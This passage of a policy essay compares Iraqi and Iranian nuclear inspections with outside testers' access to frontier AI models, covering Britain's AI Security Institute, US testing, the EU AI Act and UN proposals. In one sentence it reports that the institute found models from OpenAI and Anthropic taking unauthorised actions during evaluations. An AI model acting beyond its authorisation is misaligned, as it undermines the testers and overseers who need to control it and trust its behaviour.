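It also matters what inspectors can do during the delay and who knows the terms. The Agreed Framework kept IAEA staff at the frozen facilities, and the United States had the text sent to every IAEA member, so other governments could see that the inspections were delayed. The 1969 understanding between Nixon and Meir was secret and, as far as the documents show, set no date for new visits and provided no monitoring to replace them.

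A government may still decide that preventing a war is worth giving up inspectors' access, and in 1994 that was a serious argument. But when the inspectors work for an international body, its other members have a claim to know what one sponsoring state is giving up, because they must rely on whatever the inspectors can still find out.

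## Access opened by threats and closed by war

Iraq shut UNMOVIC out for almost three years after the Security Council created it, although the Council had offered to suspend sanctions in return for cooperation. On 12 September 2002 President George W. Bush made clear to the UN General Assembly that the United States would act against Iraq if the Council did not. Four days later Iraq agreed to readmit inspectors.

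A threat seems to have succeeded where an offer had failed. Charles Duelfer, UNSCOM's former deputy chairman, thought that Iraq had decided earlier. *Former U.N. Weapons Inspectors Describe Iraq's Concealment Tactics* (Silverman, 2002) reports that he had heard indirectly from Iraqis that their government made the decision in February and knew it could buy time. Even so, the decision would have followed an American threat, since Bush had called Iraq part of an "axis of evil" in January.

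### What Resolution 1441 allowed

The Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1441 on 8 November 2002, warning Iraq of "serious consequences" if it kept breaking its obligations. According to Silverman's summary, inspectors were entitled to travel anywhere, to have UN guards, and to get immediate and unconditional access to every site. They could interview people without Iraqi officials present, inside Iraq or abroad.

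Several of the terms reversed concessions from the 1990s. The special procedure that Annan had negotiated in 1998 for the eight presidential sites no longer applied. Inspectors could also freeze a site by declaring a zone around it where Iraq had to stop all ground and air traffic. This made it harder to drive documents away while a team waited at the gate.

The resolution did not settle who would decide that Iraq had failed to comply. Blix and ElBaradei were to report any obstruction to the Council, which would then meet to consider it. The United States said it could use force without another vote, but France and Russia disagreed. This ambiguity helped the resolution pass but left the response to the inspectors' reports open to dispute.

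### Four months of inspections

Inspections began on 27 November. By mid-March UNMOVIC had carried out more than 700 inspections at about 400 sites, including 88 that UN inspectors had never visited. The IAEA had made more than 200 visits. According to *UN Inspection in Iraq Was No Sham* (Mathews, 2004), UNMOVIC worked at full strength for only a few weeks of this period.

The most important find was a missile Iraq had declared, the Al-Samoud 2, which tests showed could fly further than the 150 kilometres the Council allowed. On 1 March Iraq began destroying these missiles under UNMOVIC's supervision, and had destroyed about 70 by the time the inspectors left. The inspectors also found 12 empty chemical warheads, then a few more, and a collection of documents. On 7 March ElBaradei told the Council that the IAEA had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme.

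Iraq let inspectors into buildings more readily than it explained its past. Blix told Arms Control Today that Iraqi officials were legalistic and proud, accepting what the resolutions required and no more. He thought interviews were the most promising way forward, but Iraq obstructed them more than any other part of the work. The threat of force got inspectors into places quickly but was less useful for getting frightened scientists to talk.

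Inspectors also had no way to prove that Iraq had nothing left. Iraq said it had destroyed its old weapons in 1991 but could not document all of it. Blix warned against equating "not accounted for" with "existing". Anthrax was the weapon UNMOVIC came closest to asserting that Iraq still had, but Blix went through the evidence with his scientists and decided that it was not compelling.

Later searches largely supported this caution. After the invasion the United States sent its own large team, the Iraq Survey Group, to find the weapons. Duelfer, who led it by the end, reported in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile and abandoned its nuclear programme in 1991, though Saddam Hussein hoped to rebuild once sanctions ended. Over the following years American soldiers found thousands of chemical munitions from before 1991, so inspectors had missed leftovers, but nobody found the active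 programmes that Washington had described.

Mathews had campaigned for inspections and wrote before the group had finished its work, but the group's final report supported her view that the UN's assessments were close to the truth. She put the cost of the first year of American searching at about $900 million, roughly 30 times what UNMOVIC had spent.

### The American timetable

By March 2003 more than 200,000 American and British troops were in the region. They gave Iraq a strong reason to cooperate, but the United States could not keep such a large force waiting indefinitely. On 7 March Blix told the Council that the remaining disarmament tasks would take months, not weeks or years. The same day Britain, with American and Spanish support, proposed a deadline of 17 March.

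The three governments did not have the votes and dropped their proposal on 17 March. Bush gave Saddam Hussein 48 hours to leave Iraq, the United States advised the inspectors to go, and Annan withdrew them. The last left on the 18th. Blix presented his list of remaining tasks to the Council on the 19th, a few hours before the bombing began.

The United States and Britain did not need a Council resolution to end the inspections, because inspectors cannot work in a country under bombardment. The Council never voted to end them, and France or Russia could have vetoed a resolution to do so. No voting rule in the Council's resolutions could have kept the inspectors in the country once their sponsors had decided to invade.

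Blix told Arms Control Today that the State Department and Bush's national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, supported UNMOVIC, and that the United States helped with training and offered equipment. But the same government was preparing an invasion that would end the inspections, so perhaps its support could not guarantee that they would last.

What inspectors would have achieved with more time is uncertain. Blix expected some further cooperation but thought that many old weapons might have remained unaccounted for. Iraq would then have stayed under long-term inspection and sanctions, a policy he could accept and Washington disliked. He conceded that the Council might have grown tired of it. If the troops had gone home, Iraq might have shut the inspectors out again, as it had in 1998. Boyd's plan was to prevent this by keeping a smaller force on Iraq's borders for as long as inspections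 lasted, but nobody tried it.

### Iran's agreement of 2015

Iran granted inspectors its widest access under a July 2015 deal with the United States, China, Russia, France, Germany and the United Kingdom, which limited its nuclear work in return for relief from sanctions. Iran provisionally applied the Additional Protocol from 16 January 2016, according to the IAEA (2025). Inspectors could also monitor uranium from the mine onwards and visit the workshops that made centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium.

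The agreement set a time limit for disputes over undeclared places, though nobody ever used the procedure. If Iran refused a visit, it had 14 days to settle the matter with the agency. If that failed, a commission of eight members had seven days to decide, by five votes, what Iran must do, and Iran had three days to do it. The United States, the three European governments and the European Union held five of the seats, so Russia and China could not block a decision by siding with Iran. A place could still stay closed for 24 days, long enough to remove papers and small equipment.

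Pressure had helped produce the agreement, since sanctions were hurting Iran's economy and Israel had talked of bombing its nuclear sites. But Iran also received a benefit that it could lose by shutting the inspectors out.

President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, although the IAEA had been reporting that Iran was keeping its commitments. The inspectors did not lose access immediately. Iran began exceeding the enrichment limits in 2019 but kept allowing the extra monitoring until 2021, apparently hoping for sanctions relief. The American withdrawal had removed much of Iran's reason for allowing that monitoring, as well as the fifth Western vote in the commission.

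### What Iran withdrew from 2021

In late November 2020, assassins killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, a leading Iranian nuclear scientist. Iran blamed Israel, and within days its parliament passed a law ordering the government to cut back monitoring unless sanctions were lifted. On 23 February 2021, Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol.

The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) reports that, as a result, the agency could no longer visit undeclared places at short notice or check the centrifuge workshops, so it does not know how many centrifuges Iran has. Iran also stopped following modified Code 3.1, which requires states to send the agency design information as soon as they decide to build a nuclear facility. The older rule, which Iran prefers, normally requires this only 180 days before nuclear material arrives. The agency regards the newer rule as binding on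 Iran.

Iran later removed monitoring cameras and withdrew its approval of several inspectors. In June 2024 the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, was still asking Iran to reverse the withdrawals, according to UN News' *Iran’s uranium stockpile grows following three years of denied access* (2024). "Denied access" is too broad, because inspectors were still visiting declared sites, and before June 2025 they did so almost daily, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. They could count the enriched uranium at those sites but could not rule out work elsewhere.

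### The strikes of June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, mainly because it had failed for years to explain nuclear material and activities at undeclared places. Israel attacked the next day, and on 22 June the United States bombed three nuclear sites.

The agency stopped its inspections when the attacks began and by the end of the month had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety. Inspectors had been due to visit a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on the day of the first strikes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran tells U.N. nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Iran had only just disclosed the plant, and in November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where it was or whether it held nuclear material.

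The greater loss was continuity of knowledge, the agency's term for an unbroken record of where nuclear material is, built from regular measurements, seals and cameras. Inspectors who lose this record must find and measure all the material again before they can restore it. Just before the war, the agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, close to the level used in weapons. With further enrichment, this could be enough for up to ten bombs. Inspectors should normally check such material every month, but by November 2026 they had not seen it for 17 months.

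On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Iranian officials complained that it had not condemned the attacks. Grossi answered that a state may not suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. The inspectors had left Iran because of the attacks, and the new law let Iran's government decide whether they could return.

### The Cairo arrangement and the return of sanctions

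Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, signed an arrangement in Cairo on 9 September to restart inspections. It covered all declared facilities, according to the IAEA, and Iran agreed to send the overdue report on the bombed sites. Over the following weeks Iran let inspectors into undamaged sites, including the Bushehr power plant and a research reactor in Tehran, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *U.N. watchdog hasn’t been able to verify Iran’s stockpile* (2025). It kept the bombed sites closed and sent no report on them.

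France, Germany and the United Kingdom had started to restore UN sanctions before the Cairo meeting. Under the 2015 agreement, the old sanctions would return 30 days after a complaint unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia and China could not stop the sanctions from returning. They returned on 28 September, and Iran said it would suspend the Cairo arrangement, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*.

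Some inspections continued until 20 November, when the Board passed a resolution demanding information about the uranium. Iran declared the Cairo arrangement over the same day. No ally of Iran could veto the European governments' penalty, the return of sanctions, but it did not restore the inspectors' access to the bombed sites. Iran might have kept them out even without the sanctions, since it had not opened those sites in the weeks before.

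In December Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's nuclear organisation, said the IAEA had no rules for inspecting a facility after a military attack. He wanted it to write some before any inspections, according to *Iran refuses inspection of nuclear sites until IAEA provides new guidelines* (Tawfeeq, 2025). The lack of rules was a practical problem, because inspectors would have to work among unstable tunnels and possibly unexploded bombs. But Iran's safeguards agreement already required a special report after such an event, and Iran could have written it without letting inspectors into the tunnels.

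### The second war

In early February 2026 the agency saw on commercial satellite images that vehicles were regularly using the entrance to the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored its most highly enriched uranium. The agency asked to visit, but Iran did not agree, replying that the tunnels and the new enrichment plant had both been attacked. The agency then offered to begin by examining the new plant's design at an office in Tehran instead of at the site.

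Meanwhile, the United States was gathering a large fleet in the region and holding indirect talks with Iran in Geneva. Grossi attended two rounds to advise on verification, and the mediators expected technical talks in Vienna the following week, according to AP's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026). By then Iran had admitted inspectors at least once to every undamaged facility except an unfinished power plant. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked again, and the agency stopped all its work in Iran for the second time.

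After that the agency could verify only Bushehr, which it inspected in June and September. In June Vice-President J.D. Vance announced that Iran would let inspectors return and called it "a major milestone". Iran's foreign ministry denied the next day that Iran planned to open the damaged sites, according to The Straits Times' *Iran says UN watchdog will not be allowed to inspect*.

On 9 September the Board referred Iran to the Security Council, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. The UK government (2026) and its partners told the Board that the agency's statute had required the referral since the June 2025 finding, and that members had twice postponed it to give Iran more time. The members had delayed enforcement for diplomatic reasons, much as sponsors had delayed inspections in Iraq. The referral may have little effect because nobody expects Russia or China to support new penalties, according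 to FDD's *IAEA Refers Iran’s Nuclear File to UN Security Council* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank that favours pressure on Iran.

In November Iran told the agency that it would not discuss inspections amid "persistent, explicit, and public threats" by Trump, though it said it would resume them fully when conditions allowed. The Straits Times' *Iran rules out UN inspections of damaged nuclear sites until war ends* quoted a deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, as saying the damaged sites would stay closed until the war had permanently ended and Iran's conditions were met. Iran also wants the United States to lift sanctions and release frozen assets. Fakti's *Iran Has Not Decided to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* reported that Iran remained in the treaty, though an influential clerical body had called for a debate on leaving.

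### Iran's charge against the agency

Iran accuses the IAEA of helping Iran's enemies by leaking secrets, giving them a pretext for attacks and refusing to condemn those attacks.

The first accusation has the least public evidence behind it. Savage Minds' *Iran's Nuclear Standoff*, a newsletter article, repeats Iran's claim that Grossi passed sensitive information about its sites to the United States and Israel, but gives no evidence for it. In November 2026 Iran also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear work, which it said might tempt inspectors into "clandestine intelligence gathering". Grossi replied in a letter that the agency would try to protect confidential information, according to The Business Times. That is a weak assurance for a government that is being bombed, though no agency could promise that its staff would never take a bribe.

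The charge that the agency's findings provided a pretext for war rests on timing. Israel attacked the day after the Board's finding in June 2025, and the second war began the day after the agency sent its members a critical report. But the agency writes reports for Board meetings on a regular schedule, and governments don't prepare a war in a day. The findings may have made the attacks easier to justify without causing them. If the agency softened its findings to prevent this, it would also be failing at its job.

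On the third charge, Grossi told the Board on the first day of the June war that nuclear facilities must never be attacked. He cited resolutions in which the agency's members called attacks on peaceful facilities a violation of international law. He did not condemn Israel or the United States by name. Iran wants a condemnation, and on 29 November 2026 Eslami said the agency could not demand inspections without one, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026).

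The agency has reason to be careful about offending Washington. In 1982, after its members rejected the credentials of Israel's delegation, the United States suspended its participation for several months. Iran can easily suspect that fear of losing American support shaped Grossi's words in 2025, though the 1982 episode does not show that it did.

Iran has a better argument, which holds even if everyone at the agency is honest. If inspectors found the uranium, they would have to report its location to a Board on which the United States sits, while Trump was threatening to bomb the same sites again. Gharibabadi said the inspections were probably meant to assess how well American weapons had worked. The inspectors' reports could serve that purpose even if the inspectors did not intend it.

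Reza Najafi, Iran's ambassador to the agency, says blaming Iran for the lost monitoring would reverse cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), from the Iranian state outlet Press TV. His argument is largely true of the bombed sites, which inspectors visited regularly until the strikes. It does not explain why Iran ended short-notice visits in 2021, left questions about undeclared material unanswered for years, or stopped visits to undamaged sites that it had opened to inspectors in the autumn of 2025.

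### When a threat is worth obeying

A threatened government has a reason to let inspectors in only if doing so makes an attack less likely. In simple terms, it should admit them if:

reduction in the chance of attack × damage from an attack > cost of what the inspectors would reveal

Suppose, as an invented example, that an attack would do 100 units of damage and the inspectors would reveal secrets worth 30. If the chance of attack is 0.8 after a refusal and 0.1 after cooperation, admitting the inspectors reduces the expected damage by 70, so the government does better to cooperate. If the sponsor would probably attack anyway, and cooperation only lowers the chance to 0.6, the reduction is 20 and the government does better to refuse. A stronger threat does not help if it raises both chances. Cooperation is even less attractive if the inspections would give the attacker a list of targets.

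In late 2002, Iraq could still hope that cooperation would prevent an invasion, or at least persuade France and Russia to oppose one. Iran had much less reason for such hope in 2026, because the United States had joined one attack and then launched another during negotiations. The American fleet off Iran's coast in February did not get inspectors into any of the bombed sites. Iran may also have wanted to hide surviving uranium or keep it to bargain with, so it might have refused inspectors access even if the United States had shown restraint.

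Supporters of the strikes can answer that access was never the main goal. FDD argues that the attacks destroyed much of Iran's ability to enrich uranium and build weapons. If so, they may have delayed an Iranian bomb more than inspections would have. But without inspectors, other governments cannot tell how much of that ability survived, and FDD acknowledges that nobody knows whether the uranium survived.

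Bushehr stayed open to inspectors through much of this. Russia supplies the plant's fuel, and FDD says Iran admits inspectors there because Russia insists. Russia was also defending Iran in Vienna, where it voted against the resolution reporting Iran to the Security Council. It could protect access only at Bushehr, where the fuel was never the agency's main worry.

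## Who controls inspectors' access to frontier AI today

Russia can insist on inspectors at Bushehr because it supplies the plant's fuel. The United States has more leverage over frontier AI, because American companies make most of the leading models and Washington can tell them who may see a model before its release. In September 2026 news broke that the White House had used this leverage to keep new models from British testers. It reversed the decision a few weeks later, after Britain lobbied against it.

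### The request to withhold models from Britain

The British government set up the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023 to look for dangerous abilities in advanced models. Its roughly 100 staff come from universities, technology companies and British intelligence agencies, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). They have found major safety gaps in every leading model they have tested, and they pass the results to the developers, who try to fix the gaps.

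AISI has no legal right to see a model. Kanishka Narayan, then a junior technology minister, told Parliament that the institute worked "in voluntary collaboration" with developers (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). When an MP asked in July 2025 whether AISI would get statutory powers, another minister replied that existing regulators were best placed to deal with most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025).

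For a long time the voluntary system worked well. A minister told the House of Lords in June 2026 that AISI had access to Mythos and Fable, two of Anthropic's most capable models, before their release (Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). In late August, AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release.

Then on 1 September Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 for approved partners only, and AISI was not among them. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* says this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release testing. That month AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, in a letter that Anthropic had made clear that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model". He also pointed to the Astra tests as evidence that AISI still had early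 access to some of the world's most capable models.

In late September, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI their newest models until American authorities had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard. The news came out the same week the prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed at the UN General Assembly that AISI play a leading part in AI safety worldwide.

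The Telegraph reported on 11 October that Washington had dropped the request after Narayan, by then minister for AI, lobbied against it. Narayan confirmed the next day that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He credited a recent summit with King Charles III for bringing ministers and technology executives together, according to NDTV Profit. When a reporter asked how long the arrangement would last, he said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". But his conversations had made him confident that the testing would continue.

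The White House's request may not have been the reason AISI missed Mythos 5.1. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* says it was, but the model came out on 1 September, and the Russian newspaper Kommersant dates the request to the end of September. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* points out that AISI was allowed to test Mythos 5, even though that model had also gone only to selected American organisations. Anthropic may have had its own reason. In August AISI disclosed that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had taken unauthorised actions during its evaluations, and Anthropic paused some external cyber testing the same month.

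It is also unclear what access Britain regained. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that the announcement did not name all the models under test, and that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access. Narayan did not say whether AISI had since received Mythos 5.1.

### Washington's security argument

A senior American official told Politico that the White House wanted to review the models and secure American systems before partners received them. The official added that the developers were American companies and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out", according to Mint.

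There is a reasonable case for this. A model that is very good at finding flaws in software can help attackers break into a hospital or a power company, so the government has a reason to let defenders repair the flaws first. Each extra tester also adds another place where a model could leak or misbehave, and AISI's own evaluations had just shown that a test can go wrong.

But AISI also helps defenders, including American ones, because it shares its findings with developers. If AISI gets a model only after launch, customers may already be using a version with faults it would have caught. A short American review, with a deadline for giving AISI the model, would have met most of the security concern, but the request, as reported, contained no such deadline.

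Delay also harms a model test less than it harms a search for hidden documents. A tester who gets the same model a month later can run the same experiments, but loses the chance to influence the release. That loss was smaller for a model like Mythos 5.1, which went to a limited group, than it would have been for one that millions of people could use on the day of its release.

Security was probably not the only consideration. In the same week, Trump dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme", and earlier in the year his government had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. The *Financial Times* had already reported that British officials saw Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1 as a sign of a wider protectionist shift among American technology companies.

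### How far the UNSCOM comparison goes

The dispute resembles Albright's calls to Butler. A powerful government privately asked for restraint while remaining on good terms with the testers, and the public learned of it from journalists. The White House only made a request, but companies had good reason to comply because the government had recently shown that it could close a model to foreigners altogether. British officials played the matter down, much as Butler had, and said they were working closely with Washington.

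Secrecy makes this kind of pressure hard to detect. In January 2026 an MP asked whether AISI had received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before their release. Narayan answered that the government does not give a "running commentary" on the models it tests (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). This discretion may make developers more willing to share unreleased models, but it also means Parliament may not find out if a company quietly stops sharing them. On 7 September, Byrne complained to de Zoete that his committee's July request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months (Byrne, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, 2026).

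The comparison fails because AISI lacks UNSCOM's legal powers. UNSCOM could demand entry to any building in Iraq, and Butler could have refused Albright. AISI is a department of one national government and has no right to demand access to models, so however firm its director is, he can test only the models that companies provide. The White House did not need to persuade de Zoete, because it could go directly to the companies.

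The United States also had a different role in Iraq, where it sponsored the inspectors and was an enemy of the inspected state. In AI, it hosts the companies being tested and partners with the testers, so it can restrain an inspection by the same means it would use to block one.

AISI was also more dependent than UNSCOM in one respect, because outsiders cannot buy a model before its developer sells it. UNMOVIC, by contrast, could buy commercial satellite pictures when governments were slow to share theirs. Narayan has argued that Britain should develop more technology of its own, and the government says it is investing £1.6 billion in British AI companies and hardware. This may give Britain bargaining power, but AISI cannot learn what is inside an American model by studying British ones.

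Existing agreements did not prevent the dispute either. In April 2024 AISI and its American counterpart signed an agreement to test models jointly and share access to them, according to the AI Security Institute. AISI also coordinates an international network on measuring and evaluating advanced AI, and its members include Canada, Australia, Kenya, Singapore, the European Union and the United States (Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026)). Narayan solved the problem through personal diplomacy. Britain could do this because it is a close American ally and could send ministers and a king. An international body would have no such alliance and no ministers or monarch to send, and some of the states it worked for would be American rivals.

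### Testing by the American government

The United States government has the best access of any outsider. Its testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, which in August 2024 signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to receive major new models before and after release. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it and also told it to defend American companies against foreign regulation that the administration considered burdensome.

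The agreements are voluntary, but CAISI belongs to a government that can put pressure on companies that refuse. On 26 June 2026 OpenAI announced that it was delaying the full public launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, Reuters reported. OpenAI at first gave the model only to a small group of vetted partners and told the authorities who they were. In October a new White House task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models.

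CAISI can work with the American agencies that know most about cyber attacks and biological weapons, and it can test models without sending them abroad. But other governments have little reason to accept its word that a model is safe, because it is also supposed to promote the American AI industry. The nuclear inspectorate avoids this problem by sending its own staff to check what national authorities report, but no equivalent exists for AI.

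CAISI's close ties to the administration also affect what other countries can learn. If the US government reviews each model first and then decides who gets it next, American officials will know what AISI or an international body is about to test and can estimate what it might find. UNSCOM had a similar problem when American analysts processed its U-2 film, but the United States did not control the sites being photographed, whereas a host state can decide whether a model leaves the country.

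### The European Commission's legal powers

The European Union has the only strong legal right of access outside the United States and China. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, interview staff with their consent, and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts. A developer may have to give evaluators access to the model through a programming interface or, if they need more, through other means, including the source code. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

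The Commission can evaluate a model if the developer's documents are not enough to show that it has complied with the Act, or to investigate a risk that could affect the whole EU. A panel of independent scientists can prompt such an investigation by sending the Commission a formal alert. The Commission's AI Office must consult a board of national representatives before an evaluation, but the Act gives the board no vote on whether it goes ahead. In this respect an AI evaluation is easier to start than a test-ban inspection, which needs 30 governments to vote in favour.

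The Act covers models that a company places on the European market and leaves out most research and development before then. A company that offers a model only to American organisations has probably not placed it on that market, so the Commission would have had weak grounds for demanding access to Mythos 5.1. The Act also exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, much as states have protected sensitive sites in chemical inspections.

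Developers who want European customers cannot easily ignore a request from the Commission, which is a better guarantee of access than a minister's confidence. But the US government can put pressure on the Commission too. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules, in his view, discriminated against American technology companies. Such a threat would affect the Commission directly, because it negotiates the EU's trade agreements as well as enforcing the AI Act. There is too little experience with its new powers to know whether it would postpone an evaluation to protect a trade deal.

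### What the companies have promised

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring outside safety evaluators into the company. *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* (Ough, 2026) reports that they would get desks, access badges and a view of how Anthropic trains its models and keeps them safe. They could publish their main findings without editorial control, including on "the access they received or didn't receive". Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI soon expressed support.

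Outside evaluators' right to publish what they were not shown may be the most valuable part of the arrangement. Chemical weapons inspectors do something similar when they record in their final report how much cooperation they received. Outside evaluators already worked with developers, but Ough calls their access limited, precarious and often remote. An evaluator in the building can notice things that a tester with a copy of the finished model cannot, such as a safety test the company decided to skip.

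A company can still end an arrangement it started voluntarily. Ough recalls that OpenAI announced a unit for controlling very powerful AI in 2023 and dissolved it within a year. An evaluator who depends on a company's invitation has a reason to avoid upsetting the company, as inspectors did when they depended on a government's voluntary donations. The evaluator could publish a complaint when leaving, but the public would then lose its only informed observer.

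Embedding evaluators at Anthropic would not protect them from the host state either. A government that can stop the company from showing a model to foreign nationals can also stop it from hosting a foreign evaluator. Amodei's promise would therefore work best for American evaluators, whose findings may be less convincing to other governments.

On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed what the White House called an accord on superintelligence. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* describes it as mainly self-regulation. An external auditor helps because it makes it harder for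 a company to hide a failure from its own board. But the accord, as reported, gives other governments no part in choosing the auditor and no right to see the results.

### American objections to an international body

Governments disagree about whether an international body should have access at all, and the United States is the firmest opponent. At a UN Security Council meeting on frontier AI on 23 September, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) calls the meeting the Council's first specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Trump told the General Assembly that the United States was well ahead of China and everyone else, and intended to keep that lead.

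The United States has consistently opposed giving international bodies authority over AI. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual discussion between governments, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. When the Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, the United States asked for a recorded vote and lost 117 to 2, with only Paraguay on its side. Lauren Lovelace of the US mission said the administration would not hand authority over AI to international bodies "that may be influenced by authoritarian regimes", according to AP (2026).

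This would be a serious objection to an inspectorate. Inspectors who can study a model's weights might copy them or tell a rival government how to, and UNSCOM's inspections suffered badly when states suspected the inspectors of spying. The objection is much weaker against the scientific panel, which cannot ask to see a model. Its job is to analyse existing research and publish an annual report (United Nations, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*, 2026). Its members serve for three years and include two American and two Chinese experts.

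The United States could also veto a Security Council mandate like UNSCOM's. A treaty would avoid the veto but bind only the countries that joined, so an American refusal would leave most of the leading companies outside it.

### The Finnish and Norwegian proposal

Twenty-two states signed a declaration on 21 September led by Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre. It says companies should accept mandatory tests before releasing a model and give qualified outside evaluators enough access to judge the risks. It also proposes common standards, shared reports of serious incidents and an international institution, according to DCNews's summary of a Politico story.

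Stubb would like an institution similar to the IAEA inside the UN, but wants to keep other options open so that governments don't reject the idea just because of its link to the UN. Støre would be happy for the G7 and, under Britain's coming presidency, the G20 to take it up, since he thinks those groups are more focused. Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, supported the plan. The United States, China, Britain, France, Italy and Poland had not signed.

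The signatories could start such an institution among themselves, and it could develop tests and train inspectors before the main host states joined. Until those states joined, it could inspect few of the most important models unless developers volunteered them. If it also copied the IAEA's system of voluntary offers from nuclear-weapon states, it would have the least access in the states that host the most capable models.

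Burnham has offered Britain as an "honest broker" that could help governments agree on a "single set of global principles and standards". He plans to make this the main subject of Britain's G20 presidency. Britain has expertise and good relations with both Washington and the European governments that want more regulation. AISI can also show other governments how testing works in practice, which most of them have never seen.

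But a broker has to be able to disappoint both sides. In late September Burnham was proposing global standards to Trump while Washington was asking companies to withhold their models from Burnham's testers. It is unclear why Britain did not sign the declaration of 22 states, but signing would have carried some risk while the government was trying to regain access to American models. China may also doubt the neutrality of an institute that recruits from British intelligence agencies.

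### China, Russia and the UN

China prefers rules made through the UN. In September its ambassador, Fu Cong, called for limits on AI and close cooperation on safety, and accused "some major powers" of trying to keep their technological lead through monopoly and digital hegemony, as the Russian outlet CNews reported. China also voted for the scientific panel in February.

This position suits a country that is behind the leader in AI and has many allies in the General Assembly. It might still be sincere, since Chinese officials have as much reason as anyone to fear a model that escapes control. But supporting UN rules is easier than letting foreign inspectors into a laboratory in Hangzhou, and Fu's reported remarks contained no such offer.

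In late November, Russia submitted a resolution to the General Assembly's economic committee, co-sponsored by Belarus, Burkina Faso, Nicaragua and North Korea. It would affirm the UN's role in discussing civilian AI, support the panel and the Global Dialogue, and call for wider access to the technology. The committee approved it by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Russian reports put the abstentions at 42. The full Assembly was due to take it up in December.

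China, India and Brazil voted in favour, while the United States and the European Union objected. CNews says Western governments especially disliked the passages on sharing technology and preventing a few companies and countries from monopolising AI. The EU had welcomed the scientific panel, so it may still disagree with Washington about international oversight. The vote shows how quickly a UN discussion of safety can become one about who gets the technology. Even if the Assembly adopts the text, its resolutions cannot oblige a company to open a model to inspectors.

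The two largest host states have also started talking directly. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China calls the dialogue simply an AI dialogue. The Center on International Cooperation describes the agreement on incidents as narrow.

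A hotline between the American and Chinese governments could be very useful if an American model attacked Chinese computers by accident, and they could set one up without agreeing on inspections. It might also lead to further cooperation. But if the two governments later negotiate access to each other's laboratories, other countries could learn the terms only after they are settled, as the IAEA's members did in 1994 with Washington's North Korean deal.

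### The Bridgetown summit

The UN made its latest proposal on 23 November, at the close of a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados. Guterres asked governments to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks, "backed by independent and credible oversight" (Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*). He wants shared approaches to testing, basic transparency and independent evaluation of advanced models. He also asked countries to share information about serious incidents and near misses (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026).

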